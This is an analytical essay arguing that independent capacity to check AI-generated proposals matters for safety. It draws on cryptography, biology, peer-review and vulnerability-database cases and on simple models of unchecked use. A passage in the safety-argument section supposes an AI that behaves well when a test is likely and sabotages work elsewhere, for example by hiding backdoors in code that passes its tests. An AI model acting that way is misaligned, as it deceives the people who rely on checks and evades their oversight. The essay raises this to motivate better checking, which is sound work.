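# Expanding independent capacity to check AI-generated proposals as an AI safety priority

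## What independent checking is and how it could matter for safety

AI systems now propose molecules, materials, computer code, proofs and scientific explanations in large numbers, and someone has to find out which are right. Generation means producing these proposals. Independent checking means that people or facilities with no stake in the result test a proposal without relying on the AI system's own account of it. It differs from auditing an AI model, which examines how the model behaves rather than whether a particular proposal is correct. Checking capacity is the number of proposals of a given kind that independent checkers can test, to a stated standard, in a given time. Some people want governments to fund more of this capacity, and some of them think doing so would make AI safer.

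The argument is clearest for an AI system that only answers questions. It does not run a laboratory or move money, and its users have agreed to act on an answer only after somebody has checked it. If the checks are good, a wrong or dishonest answer wastes only one test. How well people keep to this rule will depend a good deal on how long they have to wait for the check.

### Cheap checks and slow checks

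Two results that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced in autumn 2026 sit at opposite ends of the range.

In 2000, the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind much of modern cryptography. Each curve came from a "seed", a string of 20 bytes, and the National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). This left room for suspicion that the agency had searched for seeds that gave curves it could break. The usual, more innocent explanation was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had scrambled a joke sentence and later forgotten the wording. In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke-sentence theory. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic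 Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reported that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock.

Valsorda (2026), an outsider, then tested the answer with his own program, which he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The program starts the generator at a given second, cuts the output into 20-byte strings, tries each string as a seed and throws away those that give no valid curve. When it starts at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, the 1,842nd string is the published seed of the curve P-256. Other starting times give the seeds of P-192, P-224, P-384 and P-521.

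Luck cannot explain a match like that. Two years contain about 2^26 seconds, and a few thousand strings for each second make roughly 2^39 strings. A seed is 160 bits long, so a false theory of this form would have about one chance in 2^121 of matching a given seed by accident. People can therefore confirm that the answer is right without trusting Anthropic or knowing how Claude found it.

However, the procedure gives about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half. This does not matter for the security question. The method two cryptographers described in 2017 for planting a weakness needed 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed, and even with a generous allowance for the unexplained rejections, the NSA would have had barely 30.

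The other result was biological. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), published on September 23, reported that Claude agents had found an unfamiliar genetic system in DNA databases. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to 20 for closer study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). In one of them, an unusual enzyme sits beside a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats that looks somewhat like CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

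Human scientists at Anthropic did the laboratory work. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats are highly active during infection by a virus that attacks *Staphylococcus* bacteria, and that they appear as separate units. These findings do not establish what the system does. Its function was still unknown in early October, and Anthropic's announcement, as last revised on October 28, still described it as unknown.

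The search took less than a day, but the question it raised was still open a month later. The right answer for the curves had already been published, so a checker only had to see whether the procedure reached it. The enzyme has no published answer, so someone has to guess its function, design an experiment that would come out differently if the guess were wrong, and wait for the result. Robots can shorten the wait only so much because, as Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out, cell lines still need time to grow and reactions still need time to finish in an automated laboratory.

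The same essay describes an AI-generated hypothesis that a scientist could confirm on sight, but only because his team had already done the slow laboratory work needed to check it. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave Co-Scientist, one of Google DeepMind's AI agents, a problem about antibiotic resistance that his laboratory had solved but not yet published. Within two days he had five possible explanations, and the top one was the hypothesis his team had spent most of a decade establishing.

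Mathematics and software are the usual examples of fields where checking is easy, since a computer can verify a formal proof line by line or run a program against its tests. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, explain that formal proof is harder to apply in the natural sciences because they have no agreed set of axioms and because translating an informal problem into formal language can introduce errors. Translation can also go wrong in mathematics. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, note that a proof checker can confirm that a proof follows from the encoded statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement matches the intended problem. Their example is OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, some of which OpenAI later revised or withdrew. They also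 warn against using an answer's length to estimate how much work it takes to check, since a short reply can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while an expert may need very little time to check a long summary of familiar material.

### Reproduction, replication and characterization

People use "checking" for at least three different activities, and a proposal can pass one and fail another.

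Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data to see whether the result is the same. It exposes coding errors, undisclosed steps and invented numbers. Valsorda's test was a strict version because he wrote new code, which would not have inherited a bug from Anthropic's. Reproduction does not help when the data are bad, because a perfect rerun of an analysis that included a contaminated sample gives the same wrong answer.

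Replication means repeating a study with new data or new samples to see whether the finding holds. Scientists use it to catch flukes and contaminated samples. Cornelio and colleagues cite the claim that some microbes build themselves with arsenic, which other scientists could not replicate and which wasted years of the field's resources. A failed replication is harder to interpret than a failed reproduction, because the original may have been wrong or the second team may have unknowingly done something differently. A successful replication can also mislead, because two teams using the same faulty method can reach the same wrong result.

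Characterization is measuring what a material, molecule or device is and does, with instruments such as X-ray beamlines and electron microscopes. Suppose an AI system proposes a new battery material and a chemist makes a gram of it. Characterization can show whether that gram has the predicted structure and how well it conducts. It takes further work to find out whether anyone else can make the material, or whether it survives a thousand charging cycles. The enzyme system is at a similar stage. Anthropic's scientists have measured some of what it does in an infected cell but do not yet know what it is for.

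### What makes a check independent

Whether an outsider's check is independent depends largely on who pays for it, who chooses the samples, who holds the data, and whether the checker relies on the same model that produced the proposal.

Anthropic's work on protein binders, molecules made to stick to a chosen target, shows that a check can be independent in some respects but not others. Two outside laboratories tested Claude's designs, but Anthropic reported the results itself, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The company announced success against 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic also chose the targets, which matters because the share of designs that worked ranged from 90% on some targets down to 0%, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Even an honest laboratory would have measured a high success rate if it had received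 only the easy targets. Anthropic guarded against this in part by including standard benchmark targets, for which other groups have published their own rates. Full independence would also require that someone with no interest in the outcome choose what to test, and that the laboratory be free to publish a bad result.

Even the curve case falls slightly short of that standard. Valsorda had organized a bounty for the answer, and he has written that speculation about the seeds was harming confidence in sound cryptography, so he presumably welcomed an innocent explanation. Amir Omidi is listed both as one of the Anthropic solvers and as a contributor to the bounty. Neither fact undermines the check, because Valsorda's code is public and a skeptic can run it. The checker's motives hardly matter when a check is that easy to repeat, but they matter far more in a biology laboratory, where repeating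 the test may take a year and most readers will have to trust the reported result.

Independent checking can also depend on who controls the data, as the enzyme case illustrates. A University of Copenhagen expert said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts. The match is evidence that the system is real only if the Copenhagen work did not reach the agents. Checking that would require records of what went into the model, because no experiment on viruses can settle it.

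An AI checker may not be independent of the model it checks. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. A checker who catches nine of those errors leaves one. A second copy of the same model may share the misconception behind the errors, and if it catches only two, eight remain, each with a record of having passed a check. Celik and Al-Hashimi make the general point that claims supporting one another in a circle are not independent corroboration. Pairing a generator with an AI verifier can still be good engineering, as in Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a mathematics system that solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week. But that is quality control by the producer, and users who need an independent check still have to get one elsewhere.

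### The safety argument

The case for treating checking capacity as a safety measure runs through four steps.

1. Proposals outnumber tests. If 200 arrive each month and a laboratory can test 50, then after a year 1,800 are waiting, which is three years' work. Cory-Wright, in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, argues that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily grow at the pace of AI-generated ideas.
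2. Waiting becomes costly. A company sees a rival moving ahead, or a software team has a security hole and an AI-written patch for it that nobody has reviewed.
3. People act on untested answers. This is unchecked use, and it is where the rule that protected the users of the question-answering system breaks down.
4. Some of those answers are wrong, and the errors do damage. An AI system might also give answers that are misleading on purpose, and those would get through as well.

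The safety argument depends mostly on people acting on claims that are still waiting to be checked, since a long queue does no harm by itself. In Celik and Al-Hashimi's account, "verification debt", the checking still owed on a claim, begins to build up only when someone carries an unresolved claim into a later claim or decision. The enzyme system is unexplained but, as far as anyone has reported, also unused, so leaving it unchecked endangers nobody. The curve result was also low-stakes, since Anthropic told readers that they had nothing to do differently. The two cases show only how much the work of checking can vary, and neither is an example of the harm that the safety argument predicts.

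The safety argument for expanding independent checking is stronger in fields where people can use proposals before anyone checks them. Drug regulators require trials before a company may sell a medicine, so a backlog of candidate drugs mostly causes delay. A firm that installs AI-written code usually faces no such requirement, so if checking falls behind, unchecked code can quickly go into use.

Extra tests do less against deliberately misleading answers than against honest mistakes, so the two need separate treatment. Honest mistakes are largely unrelated to which proposals get tested, so testing twice as many proposals should catch about twice as many mistakes. But a system whose training had left it prone to sabotage might behave well where a test was likely and badly elsewhere. It might also produce work that passes the usual test, such as a program that does its job but contains a backdoor.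 Checkers would therefore need to choose some proposals in ways the system could not predict, and test them for more than whether they work as described.

### The scientific-productivity argument

Most published calls for more checking come from a different worry, that good ideas will go to waste. Google DeepMind urges governments to invest in public experimental facilities and automated laboratories because AI agents are producing abundant hypotheses while many scientists already struggle to get facility time. The company has an interest in this, since it builds such agents and they would be more valuable if there were more places to test their output, but that does not make its argument wrong.

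One of the essay's examples fits both arguments. Gary Peltz of Stanford University wanted to find existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Nobody could have known before the tests which of the five would work. On the productivity argument, the loss from skipping the tests would have been two promising drugs going unused, and on the safety argument, it would have been a doctor giving patients one of the other three.

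The productivity and safety arguments both support building the laboratory, but they imply different ways of running it. When there isn't room to test every proposal, a laboratory meant to speed up science will start with the most promising candidates, whereas one meant for safety should start with those that people are about to use anyway and that would do the most damage if wrong. Independence also matters less for productivity, since a company that tests its own molecules still finds out which ones work. Funding for "validation" could therefore help discovery a lot while doing very little for safety.

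### Two responses

The expected harm from using AI-generated proposals without checking them is roughly *N* × *u* × *e* × *d*, where *N* is the number of proposals, *u* is the share that people use unchecked, *e* is the share of those that are wrong, and *d* is the average damage from a wrong one.

More checking capacity can lower *u*. That capacity could be more instrument time at user facilities, the publicly funded laboratories that outside researchers apply to use. It could also be teams that only replicate results, or cloud labs, whose automated instruments outside users run remotely through software. None of this lowers *u* if people would not have waited for a test anyway.

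Limits on generation are rules or choices that reduce how much is generated, submitted or released, such as caps on submissions or slower development of AI models. They lower *N* and also affect *u*, because people have less reason to skip a shorter queue. The drawback is that limits stop good proposals along with bad ones, which could include a proposal for the next liver drug.

Differential development is the strategy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. A government could apply it here by expanding the testing of AI-generated proposals, slowing their generation, or both, because the aim is to increase the growth of testing relative to that of generation.

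## Surveys and workload records: is checking falling behind?

The case for spending more on checking assumes that testing is growing more slowly than generation. The most direct attempt to test this assumption is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published in September 2026. The study combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of 2,690 specialized scientific models such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

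### The Google and MIT survey

About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years toward later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. When asked what held up their research most, 24% named experiments and data collection, the most common answer, according to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026).

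These answers fit the idea that checking is falling behind, but they don't establish it. A list of untested hypotheses grows whenever ideas arrive faster than experiments finish, which can happen even in a laboratory that runs twice as many experiments as it used to. Roughly six in ten of the scientists did not report a longer list.

The backlog and bottleneck figures come only from the 637 survey answers. Only about 360,000 of the 15 million interactions looked like real research work, and a chat log can show that a chemist asked for ten candidate molecules but not whether anyone made them. The logs and the model inventory are better evidence about generation. Quantitative analysis and modeling made up about 42% of the research chats, and the specialized models covered 83% of the subfields in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work.

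In the same survey, around three quarters of the scientists said that AI saved them time, and the average saving was nearly seven hours a week. Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking the AI's output, and 46%, or about a third of everyone surveyed, spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that on checking still gains more than five hours.

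Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, calls this burden a "verification tax". It is mostly good news for safety, because it means many scientists do not take the answers on trust. However, their checking is not independent, since the person doing it usually wants the result to hold up.

The fields differ roughly as one would expect. In the physical sciences and engineering, 30% named experiments and data collection as their main constraint. Gamble (2026), who interviewed Codreanu, writes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the highest share of their saved time on validation. Even in computing, large simulations cost money and good benchmark data can be scarce. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that existing automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with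 animals is much harder to automate.

The gap between 24% and 30% could be due to sampling error. If, for example, 150 of the 637 scientists worked in the physical sciences and engineering, the margin of error on that group's figure would be about seven percentage points.

### How far to trust the survey

The team recruited its scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Nearly half of the sample used AI every day. If heavy users also accumulate more hypotheses, the 41% is too high an estimate for scientists in general. The choice of panel is a bigger concern than random sampling error, which is only about four percentage points either way for the whole sample.

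The scientists also had to compare their present backlog with their memory of the one they had three years earlier, since they are unlikely to have kept a count. Scientists whose laboratory had lost a technician or a grant would also report a larger backlog, and the headline percentages do not separate that from the effect of AI.

The survey also doesn't show whether the waiting hypotheses are any good. Codreanu told Gamble that the team had not looked at their quality, though he suspected that many were worth considering. If most of them are poor, the easiest remedy is to discard them, and a new laboratory would spend much of its time refuting ideas that nobody should have queued. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a survey in which scientists rated hypotheses related to their own papers, some rephrased from the paper and some proposed by AI, for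 novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. Codreanu's team could ask scientists to rate a sample of hypotheses from real backlogs in a similar way.

Google, which sponsored the survey, sells Gemini, and Google DeepMind had published its argument about a validation bottleneck in July, two months before the survey came out. The company benefits from the finding that AI saves scientists nearly a full working day each week. It has less to gain from the finding that they spend a good part of that time correcting the AI, which is some reason to believe that finding. The backlog is harder to judge, because a complaint that the tools produce more ideas than anyone can test also promotes the tools.

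### What scientists do in chat logs

OpenAI has published records that depend less on memory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The scientists came back to ask for clarification, checking or revision of an answer after about a third of requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The rate was 38% for writing and communication and 34% for research software, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026).

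Some of the other two thirds may also have been checked, because someone who runs the code that ChatGPT wrote, or looks up the paper it cited, may leave no trace in the chat. The count also includes follow-ups that are not independent checks, such as asking ChatGPT to shorten a paragraph or asking whether its own answer is right. The team used automated tools to classify the messages and did not read them. That protected the scientists' privacy but ruled out checking the classifications by hand, as 许 reported in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026).

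OpenAI's accompanying survey supports the Google result on one point. The difficulty scientists mentioned most, at 45.4%, was the time needed to check and correct output. When asked to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI, 31% of those in mathematics and statistics expected AI to bring it within three years, compared with 10% of engineers. These are guesses by people who had signed up to use AI, but the difference between fields is what one would expect if physical testing were the slow part.

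### The backlog of software flaws

Software security has something closer to a queue. Analysts at NIST, the standards agency, maintain the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of reported software flaws. They add details to each report, such as a severity score and the products affected, and security teams use these to decide what to fix first. The number of flaws waiting for these details rose from 13,000 in February 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*.

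In April 2026 NIST announced that it would stop trying to analyze every reported flaw. It now puts the most dangerous ones first. NIST moved most of the unanalyzed flaws that had entered the database before March 1 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and anyone who needs one analyzed can request it by email, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*.

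This is good evidence that a public body can fall behind on technical review. But the queue contains flaws that somebody has already reported, which analysts describe and rank, rather than untested AI proposals. Delay also does harm differently. While a flaw waits, the faulty software stays in use and its owners know less about how urgently they need to fix it, so the delay can harm people even if nobody acts on an untested answer.

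AI is probably not the main reason for the backlog. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). Part of that increase came before AI systems could find many flaws. AI may well have contributed to the jump in early 2026, but we can't tell how much from these totals because they don't separate flaws found by AI from those found by people.

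Management was a large part of the problem. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) concluded that NIST had neither cleared the backlog nor kept pace with new submissions. NIST had no strategic plan for the database, and its analysts spent much of their time calculating severity scores, even though nearly 80% of submissions already had one and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was also producing them (Help Net Security, *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*). Without a change in procedure, more funding would have paid for more of this duplicated work.

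NIST has since stopped routinely scoring flaws that arrive with a score. This avoids duplicate work but removes an independent check. The first score sometimes comes from the company that made the software, which has a reason to rate its own flaw as minor. CISA's scores can provide that check only for the flaws CISA scores.

The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General projected more than 60,000 reported flaws for 2026, so the 27,000 waiting at the end of 2025 equaled about five months of submissions at that rate. The size of the backlog will be a poorer measure of whether checking is keeping up from now on, because moving old entries to "Not Scheduled" can shrink the official queue without anyone analyzing them.

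### AI-written peer reviews

The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, had 75,800 reviews for 19,490 papers, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. That is almost four per paper, which by count alone suggests no shortage of checking. But several researchers grew suspicious of their reviews, which were oddly wordy and asked for unusual statistics. One of them, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, offered a reward to anyone who would scan the submissions for AI-generated text.

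Pangram, a company that sells a detector for such text, took up the offer. It classed 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. To see whether the detector mistook human prose for AI prose, Pangram also ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, written before ChatGPT existed, and reported no confusion between fully human and fully AI-generated text. Pangram had a product to promote, but this check makes the 21% hard to dismiss as false positives.

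AI clearly caused this change in the sense that it wrote the text. It is much less clear that reviewers used it because they had too many papers, since a reviewer with only one might do the same to save time. Detecting AI text also doesn't show whether the reviewer read the paper. A reviewer may have studied it closely and asked a chatbot to write up their notes, or may have pasted in the whole manuscript and submitted the output. ICLR allows reviewers to use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the content. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, reviewers whose reviews contain false claims or invented references risk having their own papers rejected.

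If the AI-written reviews had been distributed at random and every paper had four reviews, about 61% of the 19,490 papers would have received at least one AI-written review. Only about 40 papers would have received only AI-written reviews, so almost every author would still have had a review with some human writing in it. But the conference presumably expects several people to read each paper. If none of the reviewers behind the 15,899 AI-written reviews had read the papers, its capacity to meet that standard would have been about a fifth smaller than the number of reviews suggested.

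The ICLR papers contained less AI writing than the reviews did. Pangram found that 61% of the papers were mostly human-written and 9% had more than half AI content. Several hundred were fully AI-generated, although the conference had already removed some papers of this kind. Scientists also use AI for reviewing outside ICLR. More than a quarter of those in OpenAI's study had used it to assess manuscripts, 许 reported. A detector of AI prose cannot measure how many errors an AI reviewer catches.

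### Nobody has counted unchecked use

None of these surveys and records measures how often people act on untested AI proposals, and the size of a backlog is a poor substitute. A laboratory might have 1,000 AI-generated hypotheses that nobody has tested or used, while a company has built 20 untested AI-designed components into its products. The laboratory would look worse in a survey of backlogs, although all the danger comes from the company's components. A backlog can also shrink as the danger grows, because a proposal may drop off the list when someone gets tired of waiting and uses it untested.

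Without that number, it is hard to say whether a new testing facility would prevent harm or mainly shorten a harmless list. 许 reports that Chris Liao, a co-author of the OpenAI study, said an important open question is how many AI-generated ideas end up in final papers. Even an answer to that related question would cover only publication, and the safety argument is at least as much about what companies, hospitals and software teams do.

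A researcher could estimate unchecked use by taking a random sample of AI-generated proposals that are in use, such as changes to a company's software, and recording when people began to rely on each one and when somebody independent first tested it. The estimate would be the share with no test or with a test that came too late. Companies would have to open their records, and somebody would have to know which proposals came from AI. Identifying AI use is already a problem in science. Most journals let authors use AI if they declare it, but few do, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, said in 许's report.

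## Models of what extra checking capacity buys

Without a measured rate of unchecked use, simple arithmetic can still show how much the value of extra checking depends on that rate. The example in this section uses invented round numbers. An AI system generates 1,000 proposals a month, and 5% are true, meaning they do what the system says they do. A laboratory can run 100 tests a month. Testing passes 90% of true proposals and 5% of false ones.

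If the laboratory picks proposals at random, its 100 tests cover about 5 true ones and 95 false ones. About 4.5 of the true ones and 4.75 of the false ones pass, so a proposal that has passed is true only about 49% of the time. False proposals outnumber true ones 19 to 1, so even a 5% error rate on them produces more wrong passes than correct ones.

The laboratory can improve on this by retesting whatever passes. If the second test's errors are independent of the first's, 4.05 true proposals and 0.24 false ones pass both tests, and the share of passing proposals that are true rises to about 94%. Retesting takes only about nine extra tests and loses about one in ten of the true proposals that had passed the first.

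The gain shrinks if the two tests share errors. If half of the wrong passes came from a contaminated reagent that the laboratory uses in both tests, those proposals will pass again, and the true share will rise only to about 62%. If all the wrong passes came from causes that affect both tests, the second test would remove none of them.

Triage (choosing which proposals to test first) can also help a lot. If the laboratory can pick a batch in which 15% of the proposals are true, its 100 tests will confirm 13.5 true proposals. If it chose at random, it would need 300 tests to confirm as many.

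### More tests or fewer proposals

Suppose a government can either double the tests or halve the proposals, and that people go ahead and use 2% of whatever remains untested.

| | At the start | Twice the tests | Half the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals a month | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Tests a month | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Share tested | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| True proposals confirmed | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
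| Proposals left untested | 900 | 800 | 400 |
| Unchecked uses | 18 | 16 | 8 |

Doubling the tests and halving the proposals are equivalent by some measures. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defines "verification pressure" as the number of claims times the effort of checking one, divided by the capacity for checking, and either policy cuts it from 10 to 5. But doubling the tests also doubles the confirmed findings, while halving the proposals leaves 8 unchecked uses, half as many as doubling the tests does. To get down to 8 by testing alone, the laboratory would need 600 tests a month, six times what it started with.

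The two-to-one ratio doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. With *N* proposals and *T* tests, doubling the tests leaves *N* − 2*T* untested, and halving the proposals leaves *N*/2 − *T*, which is always half as many. The policies therefore tie when the rate of unchecked use under doubled testing is half the rate under the limit. In the example, they would tie if people used 1% of the 800 untested proposals under doubled testing and 2% of the 400 under the limit, which is 8 either way. If doubling the tests pushed the rate below 1%, it would be the better policy on both counts.

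Shorter queues could plausibly halve the rate, but a limit on proposals shortens the queue too. If every untested proposal waits its turn, the original laboratory has 10,800 waiting after a year, which would take nine years to test at 100 a month. The wait falls to four years under either policy, because doubling the tests leaves 9,600 waiting and clears 200 a month, while halving the proposals leaves 4,800 waiting and clears 100 a month. If people respond only to the length of the wait, the rate will fall by the same amount under both policies and the limit will keep its advantage.

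So to be as effective as a limit, extra testing has to change behavior in a way that a limit does not. It could, because a regulator or an insurer can more reasonably require a test when there is a public laboratory to run it. People allowed to generate only half as many proposals might also be more inclined to use each one.

The table also assumes that the number of proposals stays the same when testing expands, which may be wrong. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) models economics journals, where authors weigh the gain from acceptance against the months spent waiting, so a shorter wait makes more submissions worthwhile. If doubling the tests drew in just 100 more proposals a month, 900 would again go untested and unchecked use would return to 18.

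Limits can also divert proposals instead of stopping them. In Fourie's model, a journal's submission fee may simply send authors to the next journal down. The fee reduces referees' total work only if those authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that ask for fewer reports. In the invented example, if 400 of the 500 blocked proposals went elsewhere and stayed untested, the limit would do no better than doubling the tests.

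On the other hand, a limit could remove more bad proposals than good ones. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) argues that authors with a quota will hold back their weaker papers. It cites evidence from the International Conference on Machine Learning, where authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did. If people dropped 500 false proposals and kept all 50 true ones, 100 random tests would confirm 9, as many as doubling the tests would instead. I expect a much smaller gain with AI-generated proposals, because a chemist knows far less about each molecule on a machine-generated list than an author knows about a paper.

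Tests may also become less accurate when checkers are overloaded. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models a system in which reviews get noisier as submissions outgrow the supply of reviewers. If overload made the invented laboratory pass 10% of false proposals instead of 5%, only 32% of the proposals it passed would be true. Either policy would relieve the overload, but only experiments can show how much accuracy checkers lose when they are hurried.

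### The economics of unverified work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a related argument about the whole economy. They give every task two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience.

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a bad investment. A long feedback time makes verification expensive even if the expert spends only an hour on it, because somebody has to remain responsible for the result until then.

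In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm gives a task to AI when that costs less than the human wage. It can afford to check the work when verifying costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety. The "verifiable share" is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify.

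The gap can understate the problem, as they acknowledge, because people may be able to verify many tasks that AI cannot do. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks, people can afford to verify 50%, and 30% of tasks fall in both groups. The gap is 10 percentage points, but half of the tasks that AI does go unverified.

The harm in their model is

*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of AI work in use, *s* is the share of it that somebody has verified, and *τ* is how closely the AI follows human intentions. It is an externality, a cost that falls partly on people other than those who cause it. Catalini and colleagues call it a "Trojan Horse" because the work looks fine at first. One of their examples is code that passes all its functional tests but contains a deep vulnerability.

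Under this formula, cutting the amount of AI work reduces harm more than adding checks does, at least when little of the work is verified. Raising the verified share from 10% to 20% lowers the unverified share from 90% to 80%, so the harm falls by about 11%. Halving the amount of AI work halves the harm. Yet Catalini and colleagues call slowing automation "futile" because competing firms and nations have strong incentives to keep automating. That political judgment may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the formula. They do support having each firm cap the AI work it deploys according to how much it can verify.

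They argue for public money because a firm that learns how to check some kind of AI output creates tools, precedents and knowledge of failures that other firms can use. The firm pays the full cost but keeps only part of the benefit, so it does too little verification. Suppose a firm bears a quarter of the damage from unverified work, each unit of effort brings the same benefit, and the cost of each extra unit rises in proportion to the effort already made. The firm will then make a quarter of the effort that would be best for society, and a firm that bears none of the damage will make no effort.

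This argument supports sharing knowledge more than building laboratories. Catalini and colleagues ask governments to fund certified datasets, registries of real-world outcomes, standard evaluations and independent auditors. A public X-ray beamline fits that description if it publishes its measurements. If it tests a company's new alloy and reports the results only to the company, most of the benefit goes to a customer who could have paid for the test. Catalini and colleagues also want liability rules and mandatory insurance, which would make firms spend more on checking without the government building anything.

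Their result depends on several assumptions. In their model, growing computing power steadily lowers the cost of automation but does not appear in the main formula for the cost of verification, so the gap must widen until AI can do every task. This widening is partly a matter of definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution once it becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass a unit test, so "verification" comes to mean whatever machines cannot yet check.

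In an extension of the model, AI can do the verifying, and computing power lowers the cost of verifying as well. The extension includes a large penalty for errors that the checking AI shares with the AI it checks. Shared errors are a real concern, but the size of the penalty is assumed, not estimated, and a small penalty would make AI checking look much more useful.

They also do not model how wages would respond to a larger supply of experts, so we can't tell from their work whether a public training program would make checking cheaper. They expect experts to become scarcer as AI takes over the junior work that trains them. In the core model the wage is fixed, so more experienced checkers cost less per check because they work faster. In an extension, pay rises faster than experience. If doubling an expert's experience tripled the wage, for example, a check would cost 50% more.

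The most important assumption is that firms deploy whatever they can cheaply automate, whether or not they can verify it. In the invented example, people would then use all 900 untested proposals instead of 18. The assumption may be roughly true for some software, but Catalini and colleagues themselves expect firms to pay for expert checking in healthcare, finance and defense, where failure is expensive for the firm.

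### How fast could the gap grow?

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, makes a much more dramatic projection. Mo starts from measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every seven months, speeding up to every four months in 2024 and 2025. Five years at these rates would bring eight to 15 doublings. Mo concludes that the gap between scientific output and the ability to check it could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 if human checking capacity stays constant.

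The arithmetic is right, but task length is a poor measure of how much there is to check. An agent that progresses from one-hour tasks to 250-hour tasks might produce one long proof instead of 250 short ones. The number of proposals could also rise sharply with no change in task length if people run more copies of the same agent. Task length and the amount to check are probably connected, since an agent that can finish a whole study removes the human labor that used to limit the number of studies, but I see no reason to expect them to grow at the same rate.

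Counts of papers have grown far more slowly. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites publishers' figures showing that submissions rose by about 20% at Elsevier and more than 30% at Springer Nature between 2024 and 2025. At 30% a year, submissions would grow less than fourfold in five years, and even doubling every year would make them grow only 32-fold. Counting papers misses the many AI proposals that never become papers, but a person does at least have to check each paper that is submitted.

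The other doubtful assumption is that checking capacity stays constant. Capacity would have to triple every year for five years to keep up with 250-fold growth, or increase nearly eightfold every year to keep up with 30,000-fold growth. That might be possible for software that checks formal proofs, since people can run it on more computers, but it is very hard to imagine for laboratories.

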